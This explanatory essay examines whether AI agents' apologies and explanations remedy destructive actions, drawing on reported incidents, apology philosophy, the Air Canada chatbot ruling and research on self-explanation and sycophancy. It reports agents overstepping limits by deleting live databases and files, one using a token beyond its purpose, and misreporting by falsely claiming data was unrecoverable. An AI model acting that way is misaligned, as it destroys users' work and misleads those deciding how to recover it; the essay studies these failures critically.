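# Why an AI agent's apology or explanation does not remedy a destructive action

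## Destructive errors by AI agents and what counts as remedying them

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools as well as write text, for instance by running commands on a computer or calling an outside service. People use agents to write and repair software, tidy files and run cloud systems. This work requires permission to change things, so an agent can also take a destructive action, meaning one that removes or overwrites something of value, whether or not anyone can later restore it. Since mid-2025, news outlets have reported several cases in which an agent deleted a database, a software project or a set of documents and then wrote its user an apology, often with a detailed list of what it had done wrong.

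The messages attracted about as much attention as the deletions. Headlines called them a "confession", and one business owner who had lost a database published his agent's statement as evidence against the companies whose products he had been using. When a person admits a mistake like this, the admission is usually the start of repairing it. The person stops, reports what happened and helps to fix it. An agent's apology looks like the start of the same process. Judging how much it repairs requires some knowledge of what happens inside an agent when it deletes a file and when it writes that it is sorry.

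### How an agent acts

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot delete anything on its own. An agent combines a language model with an ordinary program that feeds text to the model, reads the output and carries out any instructions in it.

A model's context is the text it has as input when it generates output. At the start of a job, the context holds standing instructions from the company that built the agent, any rules the user has added, and the request itself. The model's output is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a short text in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies the details, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The surrounding program recognises the format, runs the command and appends the result to the context as text. The model then generates its next output from the longer context, and the cycle repeats, for a few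 rounds or for hundreds, until the model produces a closing message instead of another call. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* lists what such a system can do that a chatbot cannot: search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services.

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small software company, with a tool call a few lines long. Abdelwahab reproduces the call in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written on behalf of Railway, the company that hosted the data. The call contains the address of Railway's API (the channel through which other programs send commands to the service), a token that works as a key, the command `volumeDelete`, and the identifier of one storage volume. It did not include the agent's reason for sending it, and Railway's system did not require one. The system checked the token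 and carried out the command, as it would have for a developer's own script.

Rules against destructive actions are also text in the model's context. They make the model less likely to write a destructive call, but they do not stop the surrounding program from executing one if the model writes it anyway. This is why PocketOS's founder, Crane, calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing" in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

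A single call can also trigger far more actions than the model has read or checked. If the call starts a script, the script runs at machine speed, and the model may receive only the result. In one of the cases below, a cleanup script made about 540 deletions a second.

The same cycle produces the apology. It is text addressed to the user, so the surrounding program displays it and executes nothing. An agent may follow its apology with further tool calls, and one of those may restore a backup. The repair then comes from that call and depends on a backup already existing.

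### Five reported cases

Five publicised incidents from 2025 and 2026 illustrate the problem. The accounts come mostly from the users who suffered the losses, and the incidents became news because the loss was large or the agent's message was quotable. Nobody has counted the uneventful sessions, so we cannot estimate from these cases how often agents fail or how often they apologise.

| Case | Task | Destructive step | Agent's message | What brought the data back |
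|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Building an app, during a freeze on changes | Deletion of the live database | Apology, plus a claim that rollback would not work | Recovery by the user; the platform had checkpoints and backups |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine job in a test environment | One request that deleted a storage volume | List of the rules it had broken | Copies that Railway still held |
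| Claude Code, September 2026 | Rebuilding a test copy of a project | Script that followed 614 folder links into live files | "I broke something" | No recovery reported |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | Unknown | Loss of the finished edit; the agent's role is in dispute | None known | Nothing; the season needs a full re-edit |
| William Baude, November 2026 | Renumbering pages | Deletion of lecture notes and a syllabus | Apology for "carelessness" | Dropbox |

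The Replit case made the pattern widely known. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit, a platform where an agent builds software from users' descriptions. The project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system should change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which Fortune reported held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run commands without authorisation and had panicked on seeing empty query results, and called this "a catastrophic failure on my part".

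The agent also wrongly claimed that a rollback (returning a system to an earlier saved state) would not work in this situation. Lemkin recovered the data, manually according to Fortune. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the company had backups and a one-click restore for a whole project. A user who believed the apologetic agent would have given up on data that could still be recovered. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged what the agent told him about the database.

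The Stack doubted that "production" was the right word for what looked like a quickly built pet project, and noted that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how he worded the freeze or what was in the agent's context when it broke the freeze.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 it was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test version of the system. According to Crane, it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, using a token it took from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that nobody there knew it could also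 delete volumes. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

Crane then asked the agent for its reasons. The agent began by quoting, in capitals, a rule against guessing, then said it had guessed. It said it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the volume served other environments or read Railway's documentation. It cited its standing instruction never to run destructive commands unless a user explicitly asked. "I violated every principle I was given," it wrote, and it described deleting a database volume as "the most destructive, irreversible action possible".

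For more than a day that description seemed right. Crane wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so the newest copy he could recover was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, while customers arrived to collect cars for which the firms had no records. Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover more data. Early press reports repeated this account.

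Crane soon announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, dates the announcement to Sunday 26 April, while Farrant, in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, dates it to Monday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reproduces a post from Crane dated 27 April. Crane credited Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with restoring the data within thirty minutes of finding out. Cooper gave ABC News the same figure, but counted from when he and Crane got in touch.

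In Railway's account, Abdelwahab says the customer had seen nothing to restore because the old API route that the agent used made the backups look unavailable in the customer's interface. Abdelwahab adds that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site whether or not a customer sets up backups. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper specifies whether the engineers restored the data from the off-site copies or from the customer's own hidden ones. Either way, the copy existed before the agent acted and survived the request that deleted the volume. Abdelwahab reports that the customer got all its data back.

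An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo with the copies, permissions and time available. The PocketOS case shows why the definition includes permissions, since Crane could not reverse the deletion but Railway's staff could in half an hour. The agent's statement about irreversibility was factually wrong, and it was the part of its message that mattered most to a business deciding whether to start rebuilding three months of bookings by hand.

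No such copy has come to light in the September 2026 case. A developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software for analysing historical stock-option data. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that there were eleven repair tasks and that the first ten went through without trouble. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the files on which the agent could apply and test its fixes without changing the originals. According to Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026), the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to remove the old copy first.

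The old copy contained 614 Windows directory junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a different place on the disk, and these led to the developer's working files. The script followed the junctions and deleted the files it found there. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old copy, and the developer identified the other 48,218 as live project files.

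The deletions also reached the folder where Git, the standard tool for recording a software project's history, keeps the earlier versions that developers can go back to. Git's index survived, so it could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents were gone. The developer admitted that he had no current copy in a remote repository, on another machine. The script had already finished when the agent sent a message that addressed him by name, told him to stop and read, and continued with the words *'I broke something'*, which Fadilpašić (2026) used as a headline. Commenters on Reddit suggested file-recovery software and Windows shadow copies, which are automatic snapshots of a disk. The reported size of the loss comes from the developer's own post, which has since been deleted, and Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed it independently.

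The television case is the weakest of the five as evidence about agents. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, relayed a report on 14 October that an agent had deleted the whole final cut of a Swedish reality competition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* added that the agent had access to the production server, and TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* put the lost work at "hundreds of days". Two days after the first report, the broadcaster, TV4, instead blamed human error and a failed backup, according to Prada (2026) in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*.

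Both versions could be true, since giving an agent write access to a finished season without a working backup would be a human error. The agent's part remains unproven, but *The Challenge Sverige* needs a full re-edit and will not premiere until 2027. A re-edit is possible only if the raw footage survived, so even this slow and expensive recovery depends on material that existed before the loss.

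William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in his documents, and it deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus. He came back from lunch to find a message admitting the error, according to Говорит Москва's *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго*. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes another line, evidently a reply to his reaction: "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness." Baude recovered all the files because Dropbox, the online storage service, still had them. He told the story publicly as a warning about using AI for mundane chores.

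His agent's apology was about as frank as the one in the September case. One user soon got his files back because the deletion had not reached a second copy, but the other had no surviving copy and, as far as anyone has reported, did not recover his files.

### The five tasks of remediation

Remedying a destructive action consists of stopping the damage, restoring what was lost, finding the cause, preventing a repeat and compensating for any remaining loss. An apology or explanation is a remedy to the extent that it does one of these things or gives real help to someone who does.

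The first step in remedying a destructive error is to stop, but agents often stop too late. In the cases that lasted nine seconds and 103 seconds, no one had time to step in, and in the September case the warning arrived after the script had ended. A prompt and honest warning is still useful. Abdelwahab observes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it, so an agent that halts and alerts the user at least avoids that. Prompt notice also makes recovery more likely. File-recovery software works only until new data overwrites the old, and a service that holds deleted data for 48 hours, as Railway now does for every deletion, helps only customers who learn of the loss within that time. Baude knew what was missing as soon as he returned to his desk. If the agent had finished the page numbers and said nothing, he might not have found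 out until the morning of a lecture.

Restoring lost data requires a surviving copy, or the raw material and labour to rebuild it. An agent can help by stating accurately where the copy is and whether it still works. In the two cases where an agent's statement concerned recovery, the statement was wrong. Replit's agent ruled out a rollback, and the PocketOS agent called the deletion irreversible. Two cases are too few to establish a tendency, but they give users good reason to check with the platform, hosting company or storage service before accepting an agent's word that data is gone.

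A detailed explanation seems most useful for finding the cause. In the PocketOS message, the agent said that nobody had asked for a deletion and pointed to an unchecked assumption about what the volume served, which is a sensible place for an investigator to begin. It is a separate question whether the agent actually made that assumption or only produced a plausible account of it afterwards.

The agent's message also left out much of the cause. The token carried access to the entire account, and the old API route lacked the 48-hour delay that Railway's dashboard already applied to the same action. These facts came from Crane and Railway's engineers, who still disagree about the tokens. Crane wrote that they could not be restricted at all, while Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, down to a single project, and concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.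 In the September case, the explanation involving junctions likewise comes from the developer's own analysis, and the count of deleted files comes from the script's log.

Preventing a repeat requires a change that will still be in place the next time an agent writes a similar call. Railway extended its delay to deletions made through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. At Replit, Masad announced automatic separation of development and live databases, improvements to rollback, and a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without risking their code. People made these changes to the systems around the agent, so the changes hold whatever the agent writes. An apology could help prevent a repeat only by changing the agent's later behaviour, and that effect would have to be measured.

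Some loss usually remains even after a good recovery. PocketOS's customers had already spent a Saturday doing emergency paperwork by the time the data came back. While the company was still running on its three-month-old copy, the payment system kept billing its newest customers, who had no accounts in the restored database. Crane expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to clear up. He had also contacted lawyers. TV4 faces months of editing and a missed season. Remedying such losses takes money, labour or some other form of redress, which has to come from a person or company able to provide it.

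## What an apology does between people and which parts an agent can supply

Money does not always give a wronged person what they want. In *Just Apologies*, the philosopher Nick Smith (2013) describes a woman whose employers fired her days after she told them she was pregnant. She had a strong legal case and could have used the money, but she never sued, because she wanted her employers to admit the wrong and promise never to repeat it, and she doubted that a lawsuit would get her that. In *The relevance of apology to reparations for historical injustice*, Bennett (2026) argues that apology is an essential part of putting a wrong right because it marks how serious the wrong was. How much of this applies to an AI agent depends on what an apology consists of.

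### The parts of a full apology

In *I Was Wrong* (2008), Smith describes an ideal he calls the categorical apology. Its twelve elements fall roughly into five parts: an agreed record of the facts, acceptance of blame, regret, a commitment to reform, and redress. Smith uses the ideal as a benchmark. He does not think every apology has to meet it, or that one that falls short is worthless.

The record of the facts has to be detailed, and the offender and the victim have to agree on it. "I acted badly" is too vague. When intent matters, the offender also has to say what they intended at the time, which the victim may have no other way of learning. Without such a record, an offender can apologise for a small wrong and leave a larger one unmentioned.

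Accepting blame goes further than expressing sympathy. Smith contrasts "I am sorry your daughter died" with "I deserve blame for killing your daughter". Only the person responsible has the standing to accept blame, so a lawyer or spokesperson cannot do it for them. Smith cites an experiment in which the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt asked people whether they would accept a settlement offer after an accident. With no apology, 52% were inclined to accept, compared with 73% when the apology took responsibility. When the apology only expressed sympathy, 35% were inclined to accept and far more people were unsure.

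Smith uses "regret" to mean believing that one acted wrongly and wishing one could undo it. Someone who would do the same again may be sorry about the consequences but does not regret the act. To the victim, regret is a sign that the offender now accepts the principle they broke.

A commitment to reform helps the victim decide whether it is safe to deal with the offender again. Smith criticises Robbennolt's experiment because her "full apology" admits fault but promises nothing, so an offender could give it and do the same thing the next day. In redress, the offender provides a remedy in proportion to the harm that remains, as far as he or she is able.

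The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Smith's account of apology the strictest. It finds growing agreement on acknowledging the act, taking responsibility, feeling regret and intending not to repeat it, but does not include redress among these. According to Murphy's review of Smith's later book, *Justice Through Apologies*, Smith reduced his list to four duties: give a detailed account, accept blame where appropriate, provide compensation and do not repeat the offence. None of the four is a feeling, which matters when the apology comes from a machine.

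### The argument that chatbots cannot apologise

In *Chatbot apologies: Beyond bullshit*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that chatbots cannot apologise in any serious sense. The subtitle alludes to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for statements that a speaker makes without caring whether they are true. An apology is not true or false in the way a statement is, so Magnus and colleagues look for a different fault and find it in the speaker rather than in the words.

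1. To apologise is to perform an act, and only a speaker with the right agency and social standing can perform it.
2. The speaker must also have first-person attitudes, such as the belief that *I* did this and that it was wrong.
3. Chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, and even if they had some, they would lack first-person ones.
4. An apology repairs a relationship only if the speaker can answer for its conduct and make a credible commitment to change it.
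5. Chatbots cannot make plans or maintain long-term relationships, so they cannot make such a commitment.
6. A chatbot's apology is therefore at most a rote apology, like the recorded message that plays while a caller waits for the bank.

An umpire's call is an example of an act that a speaker performs with words. A spectator can shout the same word from the stands, but the shout has no effect on the game.

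The claim that chatbots have no beliefs is the most open to dispute. Magnus and colleagues quote two philosophers, Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, who think it likely that the models behind advanced chatbots have representations at least somewhat like beliefs. Magnus and colleagues doubt it, and add that a chatbot with beliefs about the world might still have none about itself. They argue that it writes "I" because its training text is full of other people's first-person sentences. That explains where the word comes from, but whether a model can also represent itself is a question for experiment.

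Anyone can observe the evidence for the claims about commitment. Many chatbots keep nothing from a conversation once the user closes it. Better versions can, but a user may not have that feature or may have turned it off for privacy. Chatbots also apologise for things they have not done. The AI Weirdness post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes getting ChatGPT to apologise for advice to plant radishes too late in the season. ChatGPT had given no such advice, but it explained the reasoning behind it and promised to do better with radishes in future. If a person apologised to everyone who complained, with or without cause, others would soon give their apologies little weight.

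If new research showed that language models have beliefs about themselves, and even something like remorse, the claims about beliefs and first-person attitudes would be wrong, but the practical obstacles would remain. Even if the PocketOS agent had felt remorse, its token would still have given it access to the entire account, and PocketOS could not have recovered any money from the agent. Standing, memory and the power to keep a commitment depend largely on law, custom and the product built around the model.

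A model with no inner life could still run inside a product that records each mistake and blocks the same command next time. Magnus and colleagues rightly point out that better performance after an apology does not show a change of heart, but the block would protect a user's database without one.

### Apology without regret

Human apologies often work without sincere regret too. A review of Smith's *I Was Wrong* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* cites the philosopher Richard Joyce, who holds that sincerity is desirable but not necessary and that insincere apologies can serve useful social purposes. Smith does not deny that insincere apologies can be useful in this way.

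Kureha (2023), in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, defends some machine apologies on similar grounds. One example is Erica, an android that apologises when it fails to catch what someone has said. Nobody behind the machine has done anything seriously wrong, the person only has to repeat a sentence, and the apology keeps the conversation going. Kureha objects when a machine's apology would hide a serious human fault. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay spread hate speech, the company apologised instead of the chatbot. Kureha thinks this was right, because Microsoft had not tested the system well enough against abuse.

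Deleting a company's live database is much closer to Tay's case than to Erica's, because the harm is large and people have often contributed to it, for instance by issuing a token that can delete far more than the job requires. A purely conventional apology also tends to benefit whoever would otherwise face the complaint. Smith cites a 2009 study from Nottingham in which 45% of aggrieved customers withdrew a complaint after an electronic apology, compared with 23% of those offered cash. A customer who has lost records may give up compensation by dropping the complaint.

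A better defence is that an agent's apology can be useful as information. The philosopher Fintan Mallory suggests that people treat a chatbot's statements as a kind of make-believe. Magnus and colleagues compare this to using Orion's belt to find a star, which doesn't require believing in a hunter in the sky. They accept, for the sake of argument, that people can learn about the world from a chatbot's statements in this way. They deny that this works for apologies, since people learn nothing about the world beyond the chatbot by pretending it is sorry. They allow an exception for a chatbot that apologised more strongly for graver mistakes and declined to apologise when it had made none, because users could learn something from its apologies.

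The factual part of an agent's message should therefore be read separately from the apology. "I deleted the volume without checking what it served" is useful if it is true. "I am sorry" adds information only if the agent would have left it out had it done nothing wrong, and the radish example shows that a chatbot can apologize even then. Users still tend to prefer apologies with explanation and empathy, according to Ashktorab and colleagues' *Who's Sorry Now* (2025).

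### What a deployed agent can supply

The factual record is the part of Smith's ideal apology that an agent comes closest to supplying. The PocketOS agent admitted the deletion and listed the rules it had broken, in far more detail than "I acted badly". But Smith asks for a record that both sides have corroborated, so somebody still has to check the agent's account against the logs and the platform's settings.

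An agent can also write the words that accept blame, such as an admission that it violated every principle it was given, but unlike a person, it risks nothing by doing so. Smith notes that in court an admission of guilt can amount to complete defeat, which is why lawyers so often advise against apologising. An agent's admission may even mislead, since Kureha warns that machine apologies encourage people to blame the machine and lose sight of the people responsible for it. Nobody can yet tell whether an agent feels anything like regret when it apologises.

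An agent can reform only if it has memory and some control over its future conduct. As AI Weirdness points out, ChatGPT's promise about radishes has no effect on new conversations or on other people's. Some products carry notes from one session to the next, but a promise saved this way is just another instruction, no more binding than the rule the agent already broke.

An agent also usually cannot change its own permissions. Someone else issues its keys and decides which systems it can access. If an agent could restrict its own access, it could presumably lift the restriction.

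Redress is the part of an apology that an agent is least able to supply, because it has no money. It can offer work, such as restoring a backup or rewriting lost files, but the user normally pays for that too. In an example from Magnus and colleagues, a user began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that an earlier wrong answer had cost $130. Copilot replied, "I want to help make things right", but offered only to look into the topic again.

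### Who can supply the rest

After Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, the company supplied much of what the agent could not. According to SFist, chief executive Amjad Masad publicly acknowledged the deletion, called it "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. He also announced the separate databases and better rollback described earlier. The company later corrected the agent's false claim about recovery, attributing it to "hallucination". Lemkin praised the "mega improvements" and planned to keep using the app, though he wrote that AI agents "cannot be trusted".

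Separating the databases is a real reform because it removes the agent's route to the live data. The refund is weaker redress because it returns what the customer paid for the service, which may be far less than the loss cost. Smith is suspicious of corporate apologies in general. He notes that many people see them as a calculated way to protect profits, and he worries that individuals use them to hide their own part in a wrong. But the company's motives don't change what a refund and a separate database are worth to the customer.

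Some companies offer redress only when someone forces them to. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Another page on the site said the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt booked flights, applied within the 90 days and spent months trying to get the money. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt now had an acknowledgement and a prospect of reform, but no refund. Getting one took another year and a ruling by British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

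Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Rivers ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The $200 coupon that the airline had offered as a goodwill gesture did not reduce the award because Moffatt had not accepted it.

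The ruling fits a common view among philosophers that a company makes statements and promises through its chatbot. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts this view for simple purchases but rejects it for systems that keep learning after the sale. Neither the company nor its engineers can predict or control what such a system will promise, so Löhr concludes that no human is answerable for the promise. This objection has some force against an agent's "I will never do this again". But Löhr still holds companies responsible for defective products, and a customer could complain that a test tool is defective if it can reach a live database, without relying on any promise by the agent.

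It is uncertain how far the Air Canada ruling extends to agents. Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision, and the law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that it does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) reads the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

The Moffatt case also concerns a false statement, so it fits an agent's wrong claim about recovery better than it fits the deletion itself. If an agent wrongly told a customer that a rollback was impossible, and the customer believed it and paid to rebuild data that the platform still held, the complaint would look much like Moffatt's. The contract could still change the result. Air Canada tried to rely on its terms but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant passages, so Rivers did not have to decide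 whether they would have protected the airline.

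## How an agent produces an explanation of its own action

When a user asks an agent "Why did you delete it?", the surrounding program adds the question to the end of the context and runs the model again. The reply is a post-hoc explanation, an account the model writes after the action. The model writes it the same way it wrote the deletion command. It processes the whole context and scores every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The program picks either the one with the highest score or one drawn at random with odds that depend on the scores, then adds it to the context. This repeats until the reply is complete.

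How an agent explains its own action depends on how its model was trained. The model first learns to continue huge amounts of human writing, in which people who have to explain a mistake nearly always give a reason. Its developers then train it towards replies that people rate well. Developers don't normally compare the model's account of an action with the real cause at either stage, and they seldom know that cause.

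The question also changes the model's state before the model answers. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a guessing game. A user tells a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number and the model writes "7". If someone plays the game many times with random sampling turned off until the final reply, every run is identical up to that point, yet the final answers can differ. The model therefore can't have chosen a different number in each run before the final reply.

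An agent's stated reason can come about in the same way. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That assumption may have influenced the command, or the agent may have first produced it in the explanation, as a reason that fit a deletion already on the record. Readers can't tell which happened from the agent's statement alone, because it would read the same either way.

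### Three sources for the answer

The record of commands and results in the context is a good source for what happened and in what order. It can also support statements about what did not happen. For example, if the context contains no call that opened Railway's documentation, the model can correctly write that it never read the documentation. But the record may contain no reason for a command and little detail about what a script did.

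Many models also write out reasoning before they act. If those notes are still in the context, the model can use them to explain itself, and they are better evidence than anything it writes after the action. A note such as "this volume belongs to staging" would show that the model made that assumption before acting. Some products drop earlier reasoning from the context to save space, though, and the notes can also leave out the real cause. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, cites earlier experiments in which details planted in a prompt biased a model's written reasoning, and concludes that the reasoning is not always what produces the answer.

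The most direct source is the model's activations, the numbers it computes layer by layer as it processes text. They include whatever led to the deletion command. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the processing of each new word uses intermediate results from earlier positions in the text. The model can therefore, in principle, use activations from the moment of the deletion when it writes the explanation.

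Each layer can use only what earlier positions computed up to the same depth, so results from the upper layers become available when few layers remain to turn them into words. If the program has since replaced the older context with a summary, or if the user asks for an explanation in a new session, the model can't access the old activations and has only text to work from.

### Quoted rules and claimed panic

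The PocketOS agent quoted a rule against guessing. Its standing instructions were in its context, so the simplest explanation is that the model copied the rule from there. The quotation shows that the rule was present but does not explain why the agent did not follow it.

The model may have given more weight to the credential error and the unfinished job than to an instruction much further back in the text. Or it may never have connected the rule with the command, because nothing in the context marked the volume as live. Clearer labels on live data might fix the second problem but would do little for the first. The agent's list of broken rules fits both possibilities equally well. A different model could probably produce much the same list from the same transcript, without knowing what had happened inside the original model.

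Anyone with the logs could check the empty query results and unauthorised commands that Replit's agent described, but the logs can't be used to check its claim that it panicked. People often say they panicked when they explain a hasty mistake, so a model is likely to write that too, whatever happened inside it. Some internal state may have made rash commands more likely, but finding it would require measuring the model's activations.

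### How the wording of the question shapes the answer

Someone who asks an agent "Why did you panic?" has already told it that it panicked. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether models would accept a false account of their own choices. Fifteen models compared pairs of chatbot replies, chose the better one in each pair and gave reasons. The experimenter then congratulated the model on preferring the reply it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false account in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%. In a pilot trial, DeepSeek-V3 called one reply "unhelpful and repetitive". When told it had preferred this reply, it described the same text as "focused, clear, and relevant".

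For some models, resistance depended on having their reasons in the context. When Wu left out the reasons and kept only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every error, apparently by rereading the two replies. Pressure had a much larger effect than a calm false statement. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but pushed the model to abandon it, the median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91.4%. A user who has just lost a database is more likely to apply pressure than to ask calmly.

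Models also apologize more often when users challenge them more strongly. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), the share of replies with an explicit apology rose from 22.5% after mild challenges to 33.1% after medium ones and 42.4% after strong ones, but models did not revise their claims correspondingly more often. The strength of an agent's apology may therefore reflect the anger in the user's message more than any new conclusion about the mistake.

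The influential wording can also come from a tool rather than the user. Szeider gave four models an impossible job, submitting data to a system that rejected every attempt, and required each tool call to include a rating of the model's own distress from 1 to 7. One of the tools claimed to relieve "processing strain" but did nothing for the task. After models used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect, and no run succeeded. Szeider leaves open whether the ratings were inventions or tracked an internal state that words can shift. Either way, they were a poor measure of how the work was going.

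A model can give different answers to two forms of the same question. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) compares five ways of raising the subject of a model's inner life. The rate at which the model denied having an inner life differed by as much as 89.6 percentage points, and by 33.2 points between a plain question and its negated form.

Users can allow for this by asking about the record. "List every command you ran after I announced the freeze" directs the model to text that it can copy and the user can check. "Why did you ignore the freeze?" assumes that the agent had the instruction in its context and disregarded it. If that assumption is wrong, the user may miss the model's correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models often bury their disagreement with a false premise in hedges and agreeable phrases.

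### Why the answer tends towards self-blame

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that when users questioned AI assistants, the assistants frequently admitted to mistakes they had not made. The paper traces this partly to the human judgments that developers use in training. People comparing two replies sometimes preferred a well-written reply that confirmed a user's mistaken belief over one that corrected it, so a model trained on their choices could learn to agree.

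This account of the cause is disputed, as the title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) indicates. Other training choices matter too. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers made models warmer in tone and then tested them with questions that included a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London. The warmer models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the originals.

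Models do not always give up their earlier answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) describes models that stuck to an earlier answer when it was visible and their own, but not when it was presented as another model's. Models also differ in how often they falsely admit to faults. In *Did you lie?* (2026), one Llama model falsely admitted to traits such as inventing citations in up to 20% of relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

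After a real deletion, the user already holds the agent responsible and is usually right that it ran the command. Agreeing on that point is accurate, but the model risks also agreeing with the user's other beliefs, including a motive the user has suggested.

### Sarkar's argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, gives a reason to distrust these explanations however carefully the user asks for them. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts the explanation one piece of text at a time. A true explanation would have to draw on facts about how the original output was produced, such as the training data or the model's parameters or activations. If the model cannot access those facts while it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them and is no more trustworthy than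 the original output.

Sarkar calls such a statement an "exoplanation" because it stands outside the process it seems to describe. His example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to verify a case by asking ChatGPT, which answered that the case was real and appeared in legal databases. The check failed because the second answer came from the same source as the first. Sarkar thinks exoplanations can still be useful as arguments that help a user think critically about an output. He suggests that systems add a disclaimer to them that the model cannot explain its own behaviour.

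*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects that this is the wrong standard. People who ask for an explanation want reasons that would make sense of the answer, and a model can supply those. People cannot trace their own brain activity either. Sarkar himself accepts that human explanations rarely mention neurons but still serve everyday purposes.

The objection works well for an answer in geometry, where readers can check the reasons without knowing how the model reached them. It works less well for a deletion, because several reasons may make sense and the user needs to know which one led the agent to act in order to choose a repair.

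Sarkar's argument is weaker where it depends on an "if". An explanation is indeed another run of text prediction, but that run can draw on activations from the earlier text. Researchers can test whether models use these activations at all when they describe themselves.

### Experiments on self-prediction

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can report things about itself that another model cannot work out from the same evidence. They asked the model how it would respond to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character of its response would be if it were given the start of a sentence to complete. They found the correct answer by running the model on the actual prompt.

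The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. On prompts that neither had seen in this training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Training on extra examples did not close the gap.

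In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training but gave it no new examples of predicting its own behaviour. Its predictions matched the new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and the old behaviour in 21.7%. This suggests that the predictions drew on the model's current workings as well as on remembered facts about itself.

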